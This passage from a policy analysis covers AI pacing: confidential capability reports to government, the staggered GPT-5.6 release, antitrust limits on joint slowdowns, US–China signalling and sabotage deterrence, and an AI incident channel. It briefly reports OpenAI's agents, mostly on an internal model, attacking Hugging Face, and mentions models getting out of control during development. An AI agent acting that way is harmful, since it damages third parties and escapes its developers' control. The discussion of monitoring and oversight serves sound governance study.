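CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed part of this arrangement when it suggested that a body such as CAISI could receive sensitive information about capabilities and pass it to agencies that can act on it. CSET observed that companies may feel pressure to release models that cross their own risk thresholds, because competitors, including Chinese ones, may release similar models anyway. It wanted CAISI to give guidance on this problem but did not propose matching delays. It also warned that too much government secrecy could cause mistrust between countries.

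Some information would still leak between the companies. If officials order a delay only when a company crosses a threshold, every other company learns from the order that a competitor has crossed it. A standing delay for all covered models reveals less, but it sometimes makes a company wait for no good reason.

### Honest reports, few absentees and real penalties

Officials can test a finished model themselves, but they mostly depend on the developer to learn what it is still training. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside each developer, such as the research organisation METR, could provide this information. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions whether these evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine points out that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and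 is married to its president. Anthropic is paying a second evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A government could avoid this objection by choosing and paying the evaluators itself.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter only because serious government penalties back them up. Suppose that reporting a dangerous capability delays a company by 30 days, and that officials have a 50 per cent chance of catching a company that hides one. To deter hiding, the penalty must then be worse for the company than a 60-day delay. The export controls of June 2026 lasted 18 days, which would be too short to deter a company even if it were certain to be caught, but the threat of prosecution or lost contracts might.

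Nearly every serious competitor also has to take part. If five companies wait two months, a sixth that is one month behind and doesn't wait will overtake them all. Amodei therefore prefers regulating all American frontier developers to a voluntary scheme.

A company that waits must also be able to check that the same rules apply to everyone. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, released a coalition letter asking Trump to publish the framework for reviewing models. Officials could publish the rules without revealing any company's results.

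### A worked example with two races

Under the D/e rule, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. This rule can show how a domestic agreement affects a foreign race. The following example was made for this reference and is not a published result. Enmity is 1 throughout.

Two home firms are 0.1 apart, and a foreign rival is 0.4 behind the leading firm. Without coordination, the leader has to stay ahead of the second home firm, so its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the government gets the home firms to coordinate, the leader only has to stay ahead of the foreign rival, so its safety can rise to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

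Now suppose that the rival state responds to the coordination by spending more on its own developers, and that this gains it an amount g. Safety becomes

0.4 − g.

If g is 0.2, safety is 0.2, still twice the 0.1 it was when the home firms raced each other. If g is 0.3, safety is back to 0.1, and if g is 0.35, it is 0.05. Coordination therefore helps only while g is below 0.3.

If the 0.4 represented CAISI's estimate of an eight-month American lead, the home firms would be two months apart, and coordination would do harm only if the rival gained more than six months. The model's units don't really convert into months, so this is only a rough guide to scale.

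Only the progress that the rival makes because the home firms coordinate counts against coordination. A rival that was going to gain 0.35 anyway would reduce safety to 0.05 whether or not the home firms coordinated.

Two changes make coordination less valuable. If a third home firm is 0.2 behind the leader and refuses to take part, safety cannot rise above 0.2, however far behind the foreign rival is. If the home firms mind losing to each other less than losing to a foreigner, they are already safer without an agreement. With an enmity of 0.5 between them, their safety without one is 0.2, and coordination helps only while g is below 0.2.

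### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

The American government came closest to playing this role in June 2026. OpenAI had spent about a month previewing GPT-5.6 to officials, and Altman had held meetings at the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. This sequence suggests that what officials learned in confidence contributed to the delay, although they were already nervous after the alarm over Anthropic's models.

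About 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders, foreign partners and others.

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, but refusing would have been risky because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its newest models to an export order.

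OpenAI planned to spend part of this time on two more weeks of tests in which people tried to get past the model's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report in The Information that officials wanted the time for American intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

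Mondaq notes that Anthropic could again give Mythos 5 to trusted partners on the day of OpenAI's preview. For a few days, then, two competitors could offer their newest models only to customers the government knew about. But Anthropic was under an export order, while OpenAI had agreed to a request, and Fable 5 was back on general sale eight days before GPT-5.6. There is no public evidence that officials coordinated the delays.

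Executive Order 14409, whose framework was not ready in June, provides for a similar sequence. Officials could use the joint choice of trusted partners to slow the race between companies. For example, if every developer's early models went to the same hospitals and power companies, no developer would win those customers just by finishing its tests first. The order does not require this.

### Slowing development itself

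A developer can keep training its next model while the current one waits for release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, within days of the release of GPT-5.6. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, only about 5 per cent of those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an internal research model. OpenAI was therefore already testing an unreleased model by the time the public could use GPT-5.6.

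China's approval system has had a similar effect. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after regulators had approved it. In June, while still awaiting approval, Baidu announced a better version of the underlying model.

Delaying a release does little to stop a model from getting out of control inside the company, or to slow a race to build the next model. To do either, a government would have to limit what happens during development. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested limiting the computing power used for training, the kind of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

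Officials would also need different reports, because the benchmark under the executive order measures what a model can do, which reveals little about how fast its successor is improving. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that nobody has built a "speedometer" for this. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference, so a government could enforce such a limit at home much more easily than it could check one abroad.

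The publicly known slowdowns in development were the companies' own decisions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused work on its next model, Astra, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' recent pauses in testing and releasing models when they asked for tighter rules.

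The campaign for a joint slowdown has so far produced appeals and proposals. Amodei's September essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which can show officials that a slower pace has supporters but does not bind any company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further and proposed a law with speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Several bills in Congress would require audits or tests before release, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's overview, *United States*.

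The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not limit speed either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

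The accord does not make the government an intermediary, because the findings go to each company's own board. But the signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Those meetings could make the companies' test results easier to compare, and an intermediary would need comparable results. They also bring competitors together to discuss how they develop their products, which could raise antitrust concerns.

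### Could the companies legally agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explains, American courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare agreements to produce less, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge other kinds of cooperation by a "rule of reason", which compares the benefits with the harm to competition. An agreement between several developers to slow the development of their models could fall into the first category, whatever its motive. A court would be more likely to allow an agreement to invest together in safety research while each company set its own timetable.

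David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees with the pessimists. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. His argument makes sense if a disaster would shut the industry down, but a court would have to accept that forecast, which experts dispute.

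Clubic also describes a European case in which companies colluded while cooperating on a public good. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen worked together on technology to clean diesel exhaust, but also agreed not to clean it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers who agreed on a safety standard might similarly promise each other not to exceed it.

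A government can avoid part of the antitrust problem by asking each company separately to wait. If each then decides for itself, there may be no agreement between competitors. But waiting appeals to a company because its competitors will wait too, and a company that agrees to wait only if they do comes closer to an agreement with them. Informal approval from officials gives companies little protection. In the Socony-Vacuum case of 1940, oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

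In September Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. He had already said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", because the two together would protect them from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

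The companies may not need an antitrust waiver just to talk. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who was leading the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any developer that had a concrete concern. The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance. In 2014, the department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the Mondaq article notes that this statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown would require.

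The Justice Department could not fully protect the companies even if it wanted to, because private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit has already accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

### Protected agreements under the Defense Production Act

Congress has already created one way round this problem. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements that help national defence. A company that keeps to such an agreement can use it as a defence in an antitrust case, including a private lawsuit.

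The conditions are strict. The president, or a senior official acting for the president, must find a threat to national defence. The Attorney General, after consulting the chairman of the FTC, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records of them, and an agreement expires unless the government renews it. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic.

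CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* counts the Act among the most important potential tools for governing AI in national security. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to hold back powerful hacking models for 30 days while hospitals and power companies repaired their systems might qualify. An agreement to train more slowly for a year would be harder to defend under a law that Congress wrote mainly to increase production. The procedure would require the Attorney General to consult Ferguson, who is suspicious of the whole idea.

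### Penicillin and the use of pooling to go faster

During the Second World War the American government brought competing drug companies together to speed up their work on penicillin. In 1941 the Oxford scientists Howard Florey and Norman Heatley brought their penicillin research to the United States, where a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found ways to produce much more of the drug. That autumn the Committee on Medical Research, a government body, began meeting with Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. It collected reports from companies and laboratories and passed useful findings between them. From 1943 the War Production Board ran a larger programme that eventually included about 20 companies.

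American penicillin production rose nearly eightyfold, from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 1,600 billion in 1944. Pooling was only one cause, since the government also paid for factories and gave the companies priority for scarce materials. The pooling was also incomplete, because some companies kept valuable methods to themselves. Still, the committee had a view of the whole industry, as the proposed intermediary for AI would. The committee used that view to remove delays, whereas the intermediary would use it to arrange them.

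Officials who receive AI developers' reports could make the same choice. If one company had solved a training problem that was holding up another, officials could encourage it to share the solution. In the example with two home firms, suppose pooling increased the lead over the foreign rival from 0.4 to 0.5. The government could use the whole lead to raise safety to 0.5, or leave safety at 0.1 and finish sooner. A foreign government that saw American developers meeting under official supervision would find it hard to tell which was happening.

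### Would an intelligence-led body apply the brake?

In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force may decide whether to use the reports to slow the race between American companies. Trump created the force to keep America ahead, and the Director of National Intelligence leads it. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Ferguson also helps lead it, and it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies.

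A body with this mandate has good reasons to delay releases. A delay keeps a new model away from foreign intelligence services, gives American agencies time with it first, and barely slows the national effort because training continues. The reported reasons for holding back GPT-5.6 fit this pattern, although the request came from two White House offices rather than an intelligence agency. The body has less reason to slow development, because every month of slowing could reduce the lead it is supposed to protect.

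Intelligence officials would have some advantages as intermediaries. They are used to handling secrets, and they know more than a civilian regulator about how far behind foreign rivals are, so they can better judge how long the country could delay without losing its lead. They might also slow development if they saw an uncontrollable model as a threat to the state. The incidents of 2026 gave them reason to see it that way, but they responded mainly by demanding reports, and it was the companies that decided to pause.

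A civilian body would not necessarily be more willing to slow companies down. CAISI also has to advance American leadership in AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute has no major domestic developers to slow. China's leaders could order their companies to wait without worrying about an antitrust suit, but they too want a strong national industry.

The reporting system that the Pentagon's Emil Michael is building for the force will give some indication of what the American government intends. The descriptions published so far concern incidents. Officials who wanted to slow development would also have to ask each company what it is training, how much computing power it is using, and how much of the work its AI is doing.

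## How do rival states react to reports they cannot read, and what could reassure them?

If the US government used confidential reports to slow its own companies down, the Chinese government probably couldn't tell. It can read Executive Order 14409, so it knows that the NSA may test the best hacking models before the public gets them. But it can't read the framework for those tests or the results, so it has to guess what Washington has learned and will do with that information.

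### What a rival can infer

The Chinese government could explain the American tests in several ways. Washington may be hiding a long lead, may want the models for its own hackers, or may just fear that a model will damage hospitals and power grids. A government with any of these motives would test models early and keep the results secret, so Beijing can learn little about Washington's motive from the secrecy alone.

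Public documents give Beijing more evidence, and they mostly suggest the first two explanations. The executive order mentions "global AI dominance", the memorandum that followed promises a lasting advantage over all adversaries, and the NSA attacks foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. Even a Chinese analyst who is not unusually hostile could conclude from this that the tests have a military purpose.

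The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is at its worst when attack is easier than defence and the two look alike from outside. AI models that find software flaws meet the second condition, since both attackers and defenders can use them. It is less certain that they meet the first. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, but defenders with early access can repair many flaws before attackers find them.

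A government also has reason to assume the worst about a report it cannot read, because it may lose control of its own networks if it wrongly assumes that its rival is only testing for safety. Wrongly assuming that the rival is building a weapon wastes money.

A government's silence can also look bad to a rival. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 why buyers assume the worst about a seller who could prove a product's quality but says nothing. Suppose Beijing thinks the hidden American lead could be anything up to 12 months, and that Washington wants it to seem short. If Washington published every lead below six months, Beijing would take silence to mean a lead of about nine months. A government with a lead of seven months would then rather publish it too. The same reasoning would apply to longer leads, until only a government with the full 12 months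 stayed silent.

This reasoning applies less well to states than to sellers. Washington sometimes wants to look strong, it can't easily prove how far ahead it is without revealing secrets, and it keeps most intelligence secret whatever it contains. Its silence should therefore make Beijing more suspicious without convincing it of the worst.

Beijing can also check some of its guesses once a model is on sale, because Chinese testers can then find out much of what the NSA learned a month or two earlier. If several models turned out to be no better than expected, the American tests would look less sinister. But Beijing can't check its guesses about models that companies keep for themselves, such as the one that ran most of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack.

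Most of this is conjecture about how Chinese officials think, but an earlier case provides some documented evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of what Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, even though DeepMind was based in London and no intelligence agency had a published role in testing AlphaGo. Analysts who saw American power in that program are unlikely to overlook it in models that the NSA tests.

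Chinese officials have also objected to American measures they can read. In November 2026, China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed new American rules on remote access to advanced chips, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But an objection to a published rule doesn't show what Beijing infers from secret tests, and public statements are weak evidence of what its intelligence services believe.

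The evidence is clearer on how American officials react to Chinese work they can't see. The officials Qian interviewed worried that China had some secret advantage even though it was behind on benchmarks. There is little reason to expect Chinese officials to be more trusting.

### A signalling model of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how a leading state could convince a rival that it would not use its lead to threaten the rival's survival, which they call "trampling" the rival. They doubt that AI will necessarily make trampling possible, but they worry that a frightened rival might attack first whether or not it is.

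In their model, state A expects to gain a decisive advantage over state B. A is either restrained, with no wish to trample B, or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. The game then has three steps:

1. A sends a signal with a cost of *m*.
2. B sees the signal and either attacks, which costs each side *c*, or waits.
3. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. If A uses it, B loses V_B, which is more than *c*, and an aggressive A gains V_D. If A does not use it, neither side gains or loses anything, apart from any cost of the signal.

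If there is no signal and the probability that A is aggressive is *a*, B attacks when a × V_B is greater than *c*. Patell and Guest stress that a real rival would also doubt whether A will ever gain such an advantage. If the probability that it will is *q*, B attacks only when

q × a × V_B > c.

As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, let V_B be 10, *c* be 4, *a* be 0.6 and *q* be 0.5. B's expected loss from waiting is 3, less than *c*, so it waits. If B then learns that an intelligence agency is getting unreleased models and raises *q* to 0.8, the expected loss rises to 4.8 and B attacks. If A could lower *a* to 0.4 by showing that the tests were for defence, the loss would be 3.2 and B would wait again.

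B could respond less drastically than by going to war, for example by starting a crash AI programme. Suppose the programme uses resources worth 1 to B and halves its expected loss. At the original loss of 3, it would save B 1.5, so B would start it even before hearing about the intelligence agency. Secret reports could therefore intensify a race long before they created a serious risk of war.

Patell and Guest compare several kinds of costly signal. In the first, which they call tying hands, A loses *m* only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive A would gain V_D − *m* by trampling B. If *m* is at least V_D, even an aggressive A keeps its promise, so B can safely wait without knowing whether A is aggressive.

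The usual example of a reassuring commitment is a public promise that a government would be embarrassed to break. But the gain from breaking it, V_D, could be enormous. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and a state that dominated all the others would have little reason to care what those states thought.

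In this model, B learns nothing from a sunk cost, which A bears whatever it does later. An aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack, so it will bear the cost just as willingly and still act aggressively towards B afterwards. Costs that A bears in instalments fail for the same reason.

Patell and Guest think a more promising option is for A to put up collateral that it loses only if it breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host country could destroy the chips. However, the chips would have to be worth more than V_D, and a country powerful enough to overpower its rival might be able to seize them first.

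In one special case, a signal reveals which kind of state A is. The aggressive A must be so afraid of B catching up that it would rather fight now than hold an advantage without using it. The penalty for breaking the promise must also be at least V_D + c, so that the aggressive A prefers an immediate war to making the promise and breaking it. Only a restrained A then makes the promise. This does little to reassure B, because B learns that A is aggressive only when war is about to start.

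All these signals are also limited because governments change. A sincere promise is little evidence of how the next president will act, or of what the same president will want after gaining overwhelming power.

A state could also try to make trampling impossible, for example by building only models that refuse to help with it. B would then have to verify that the American models it knows about do refuse, and that there are no others. Confidential reports could help a little with the second point, because a government that knows about every advanced model at home can give B an honest list, though B would still need a reason to believe the list.

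The measures Patell and Guest suggest for now include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how models should behave, and telling more members of Congress about covert action and secret weapons developed with AI. They warn that new rules for such weapons could signal that the weapons are coming. Washington would face the same problem if it announced strict safeguards for a new class of model, because the announcement would reveal that such models exist or soon will.

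They conclude that it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was sure of both the American advantage and American aggression, but several modest measures together might be enough for a rival unsure of both. That seems right, though in the model B can only choose between war and waiting. A measure that prevents a war might do little to stop B from racing, since racing would harm B much less than war would.

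### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage can keep rival states in check. In their view, a state that seeks dominance through AI should expect others to steal its plans, disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They reason that knowing this should deter each state from trying.

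A threat to attack rivals' AI projects can deter them only if each state knows roughly how far the others have got. A state that sees too little will not act in time, so its threat will not deter anyone. It may also attack a harmless project if it sees danger where there is none.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an American project is close to a dangerous threshold, and that Chinese intelligence would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where it was close and 10 per cent of cases where it was not. After an alarm, the chance of real danger would be only about 30 per cent, so if China attacked after every alarm, about seven in ten attacks would hit a project that was no threat. If better information cut the false alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of real danger after an alarm would rise to about 81 per cent.

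Confidential reports to the US government contain information that would help Beijing avoid false alarms. Satellites can find large data centres but can't show how well a new training method works. If American developers share such details only with Washington, Beijing has to rely on weaker evidence or steal the reports. Under the argument for deterrence, even a cautious rival therefore has a reason to spy on the reports.

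Secrecy can also protect a project, because a rival can't easily disrupt important work it can't locate. But the rival then has less power to deter and more reason to act early, before the project becomes impossible to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that states will need more transparency, and suggest that AI could help inspect sites without revealing their secrets. No two governments have agreed to such inspections.

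### What different designs reveal, and to whom

A change to a government's reporting system can reassure a rival only if the rival learns something from it that a government with aggressive plans would find hard to fake.

A government could try to reassure rivals by having the reports sent to a civilian body, as Britain does. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the Commerce Department's CAISI was already testing models and working with American allies, and argues that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. But a rival can see which agency receives a report, not where it goes next. China requires companies to report software flaws to a civilian ministry, and American analysts still concluded that the reports reach state hackers. Chinese analysts could assume the same of reports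 sent to the Commerce Department. A civilian body may also know less about hacking than an intelligence agency and be easier to spy on.

A law could forbid the government to use the reports for anything except safety, but outsiders could not see whether officials obeyed it. The law also might not survive a crisis. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census answers for the duration of the war, and the Census Bureau later gave the Treasury personal information about Japanese Americans. A legal limit would be more convincing if an inspector outside the agency checked the records and published the findings. It would also require agencies to give up capabilities they could otherwise use.

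The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on another weakness, which is that nobody outside can catch a mistake when the NSA director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, as Executive Order 14409 provides. It proposes giving the assessments to research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres don't depend on money from the developers because their contracts restrict outside work. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

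Adding an assessor takes time and money. The Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon. But because of those contracts, Beijing would see one part of the American defence establishment checking another, so it would be less reassured. The extra assessor would mainly help American companies and voters, and it might give Washington more accurate results.

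The other half of the proposal could do more to reassure foreign governments. It would have NIST publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get a model early. If they clearly favoured hospitals, power companies and others with systems to defend, a foreign government could compare the criteria with the partners whose names became public. It could then check at least part of the stated purpose, although a secret programme for hackers could still exist alongside the defensive one.

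A government could also publish summaries of its tests that leave out scores and methods but state how many models it had tested, how many were covered, which agencies had used them, and how many software flaws it had reported for repair. Hickok notes that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. She accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but a summary need not reveal that.

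Publication could also alarm a rival. If the number of covered models rose suddenly, the rival would infer that American capabilities had jumped, and Gilpatric's 1961 speech illustrates the danger of announcing a lead. If a government published only reassuring results, people would soon become alarmed whenever it published nothing. A fixed schedule would help, because nobody could then read a message into the timing.

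Hickok cites news that the administration asked CAISI, days after the order, to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI still published its findings on Kimi K3 in July, but a Chinese reader would notice that these were about a Chinese model.

Finally, two governments could exchange information directly. Each would learn something it could not get from public sources, and neither would have to reveal its own information to criminals or other states. But the exchange would be useful only if each side believed the other's information, and it could help a rival catch up.

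| Design | What a rival learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to a civilian body | Who receives them first, but not who reads them later | Less expertise in hacking, and perhaps weaker security |
| Legal limits on use | The rule, but not whether officials obey it | Agencies give up useful capabilities |
| Independent assessors | Little, if the government funds them and classifies their findings | Time and money before each release |
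| Published criteria for partners | Whom early access is meant to help | Less freedom to choose partners case by case |
| Published summaries | The scale and stated purpose of the tests | May reveal a jump in capability |
| Exchange between governments | Whatever each side agrees to share | May help the rival, and is hard to verify |

Changing the agency or the assessor is the easiest step for Washington but gives Beijing the least information. Published summaries with an outside inspector are probably the best compromise, because Washington could start them without a treaty and a long series of them would be harder for an aggressive government to fake.

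### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China took a first step towards exchanging information in September 2026. They set up an AI dialogue and held its first session during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to China's commerce ministry. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue. The two governments had held separate talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

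The United States and China both said that the new dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and that the next session would take place by the end of November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Chinese officials continued to call it an AI dialogue. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to have a central role.

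The White House said the channel should help calm serious incidents. Its statement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

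Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November.

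Exchanging testing practices could make it easier for governments to reassure each other later, because those that use similar tests can understand each other's results. But Beijing would not learn from this how any American model had performed. It would learn more from an incident alert. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face, a quick message from Washington could have helped Beijing recognise that the attack was an accident.

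A government that warned its rival about an unreleased model would also reveal that the model could break into foreign networks, so each side has a reason to stay silent unless the other would discover the incident anyway. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several experts who expect the channel to cover serious cases, including Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks it would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm. Reporting only serious cases would protect more secrets but leave out near misses that the other side could learn from.

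The channel also depends on confidential reporting at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree when to tell each other. The US reporting system was apparently still unfinished in early December. Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, but that rule was not written for runaway AI models. Without such reports, a government might learn of an accident from a rival that is already angry about it. In this case, confidential reporting could help calm the race between states, as long as governments share some of the information with each other.

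Bessent is well placed to pass it on because he belongs to the Super Intelligence Force and his department leads the clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws. But he is also one of the officials responsible for keeping America ahead, and Chinese officials will read his messages with that in mind.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Patell and Guest would call this cheap talk, which proves little because a state can say it without giving anything up. They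 still see some value in regular talks, because these let each side notice when the other's intentions seem to be changing.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have shared safety knowledge with a rival before. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to fit American nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described such precautions in a public speech. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to take similar steps because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

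Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union. They say this was possible because both sides clearly benefited and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. "Designs" may be too strong a word, since what McNaughton said in public was closer to the general idea.

AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect than a lock was from a bomb. The lock did not make the bomb more powerful, but training a model on people's judgements of its answers, a common safety method, also makes the model more useful. Tests for dangerous skills can also reveal sensitive information. For instance, a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to include some knowledge of how to build one. And if two rivals develop a safety tool together, one of them could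 hide a back door in it.

The Soviet Union could also examine and improve its own locks without trusting the Americans, and Washington benefited from a safer Soviet arsenal even if it never saw the locks. Better tests would similarly help China control its own models, making accidents less likely. But Beijing could not learn from those tests whether the United States planned to use its models against China, just as Moscow could not learn from the locks whether Washington planned a first strike. Reducing the fear of a deliberate attack requires something other than shared safety knowledge.

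Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on ways to verify claims about AI, and on shared protocols, may be best suited to cooperation between rivals. Verification is closer to that remedy, because it could let one state check another's claims about its models without seeing how they work. A shared form for reporting incidents would be more like the nuclear locks, because it would be simple to explain, would not make anyone's models more capable, and would be useful even to governments that distrust each other.
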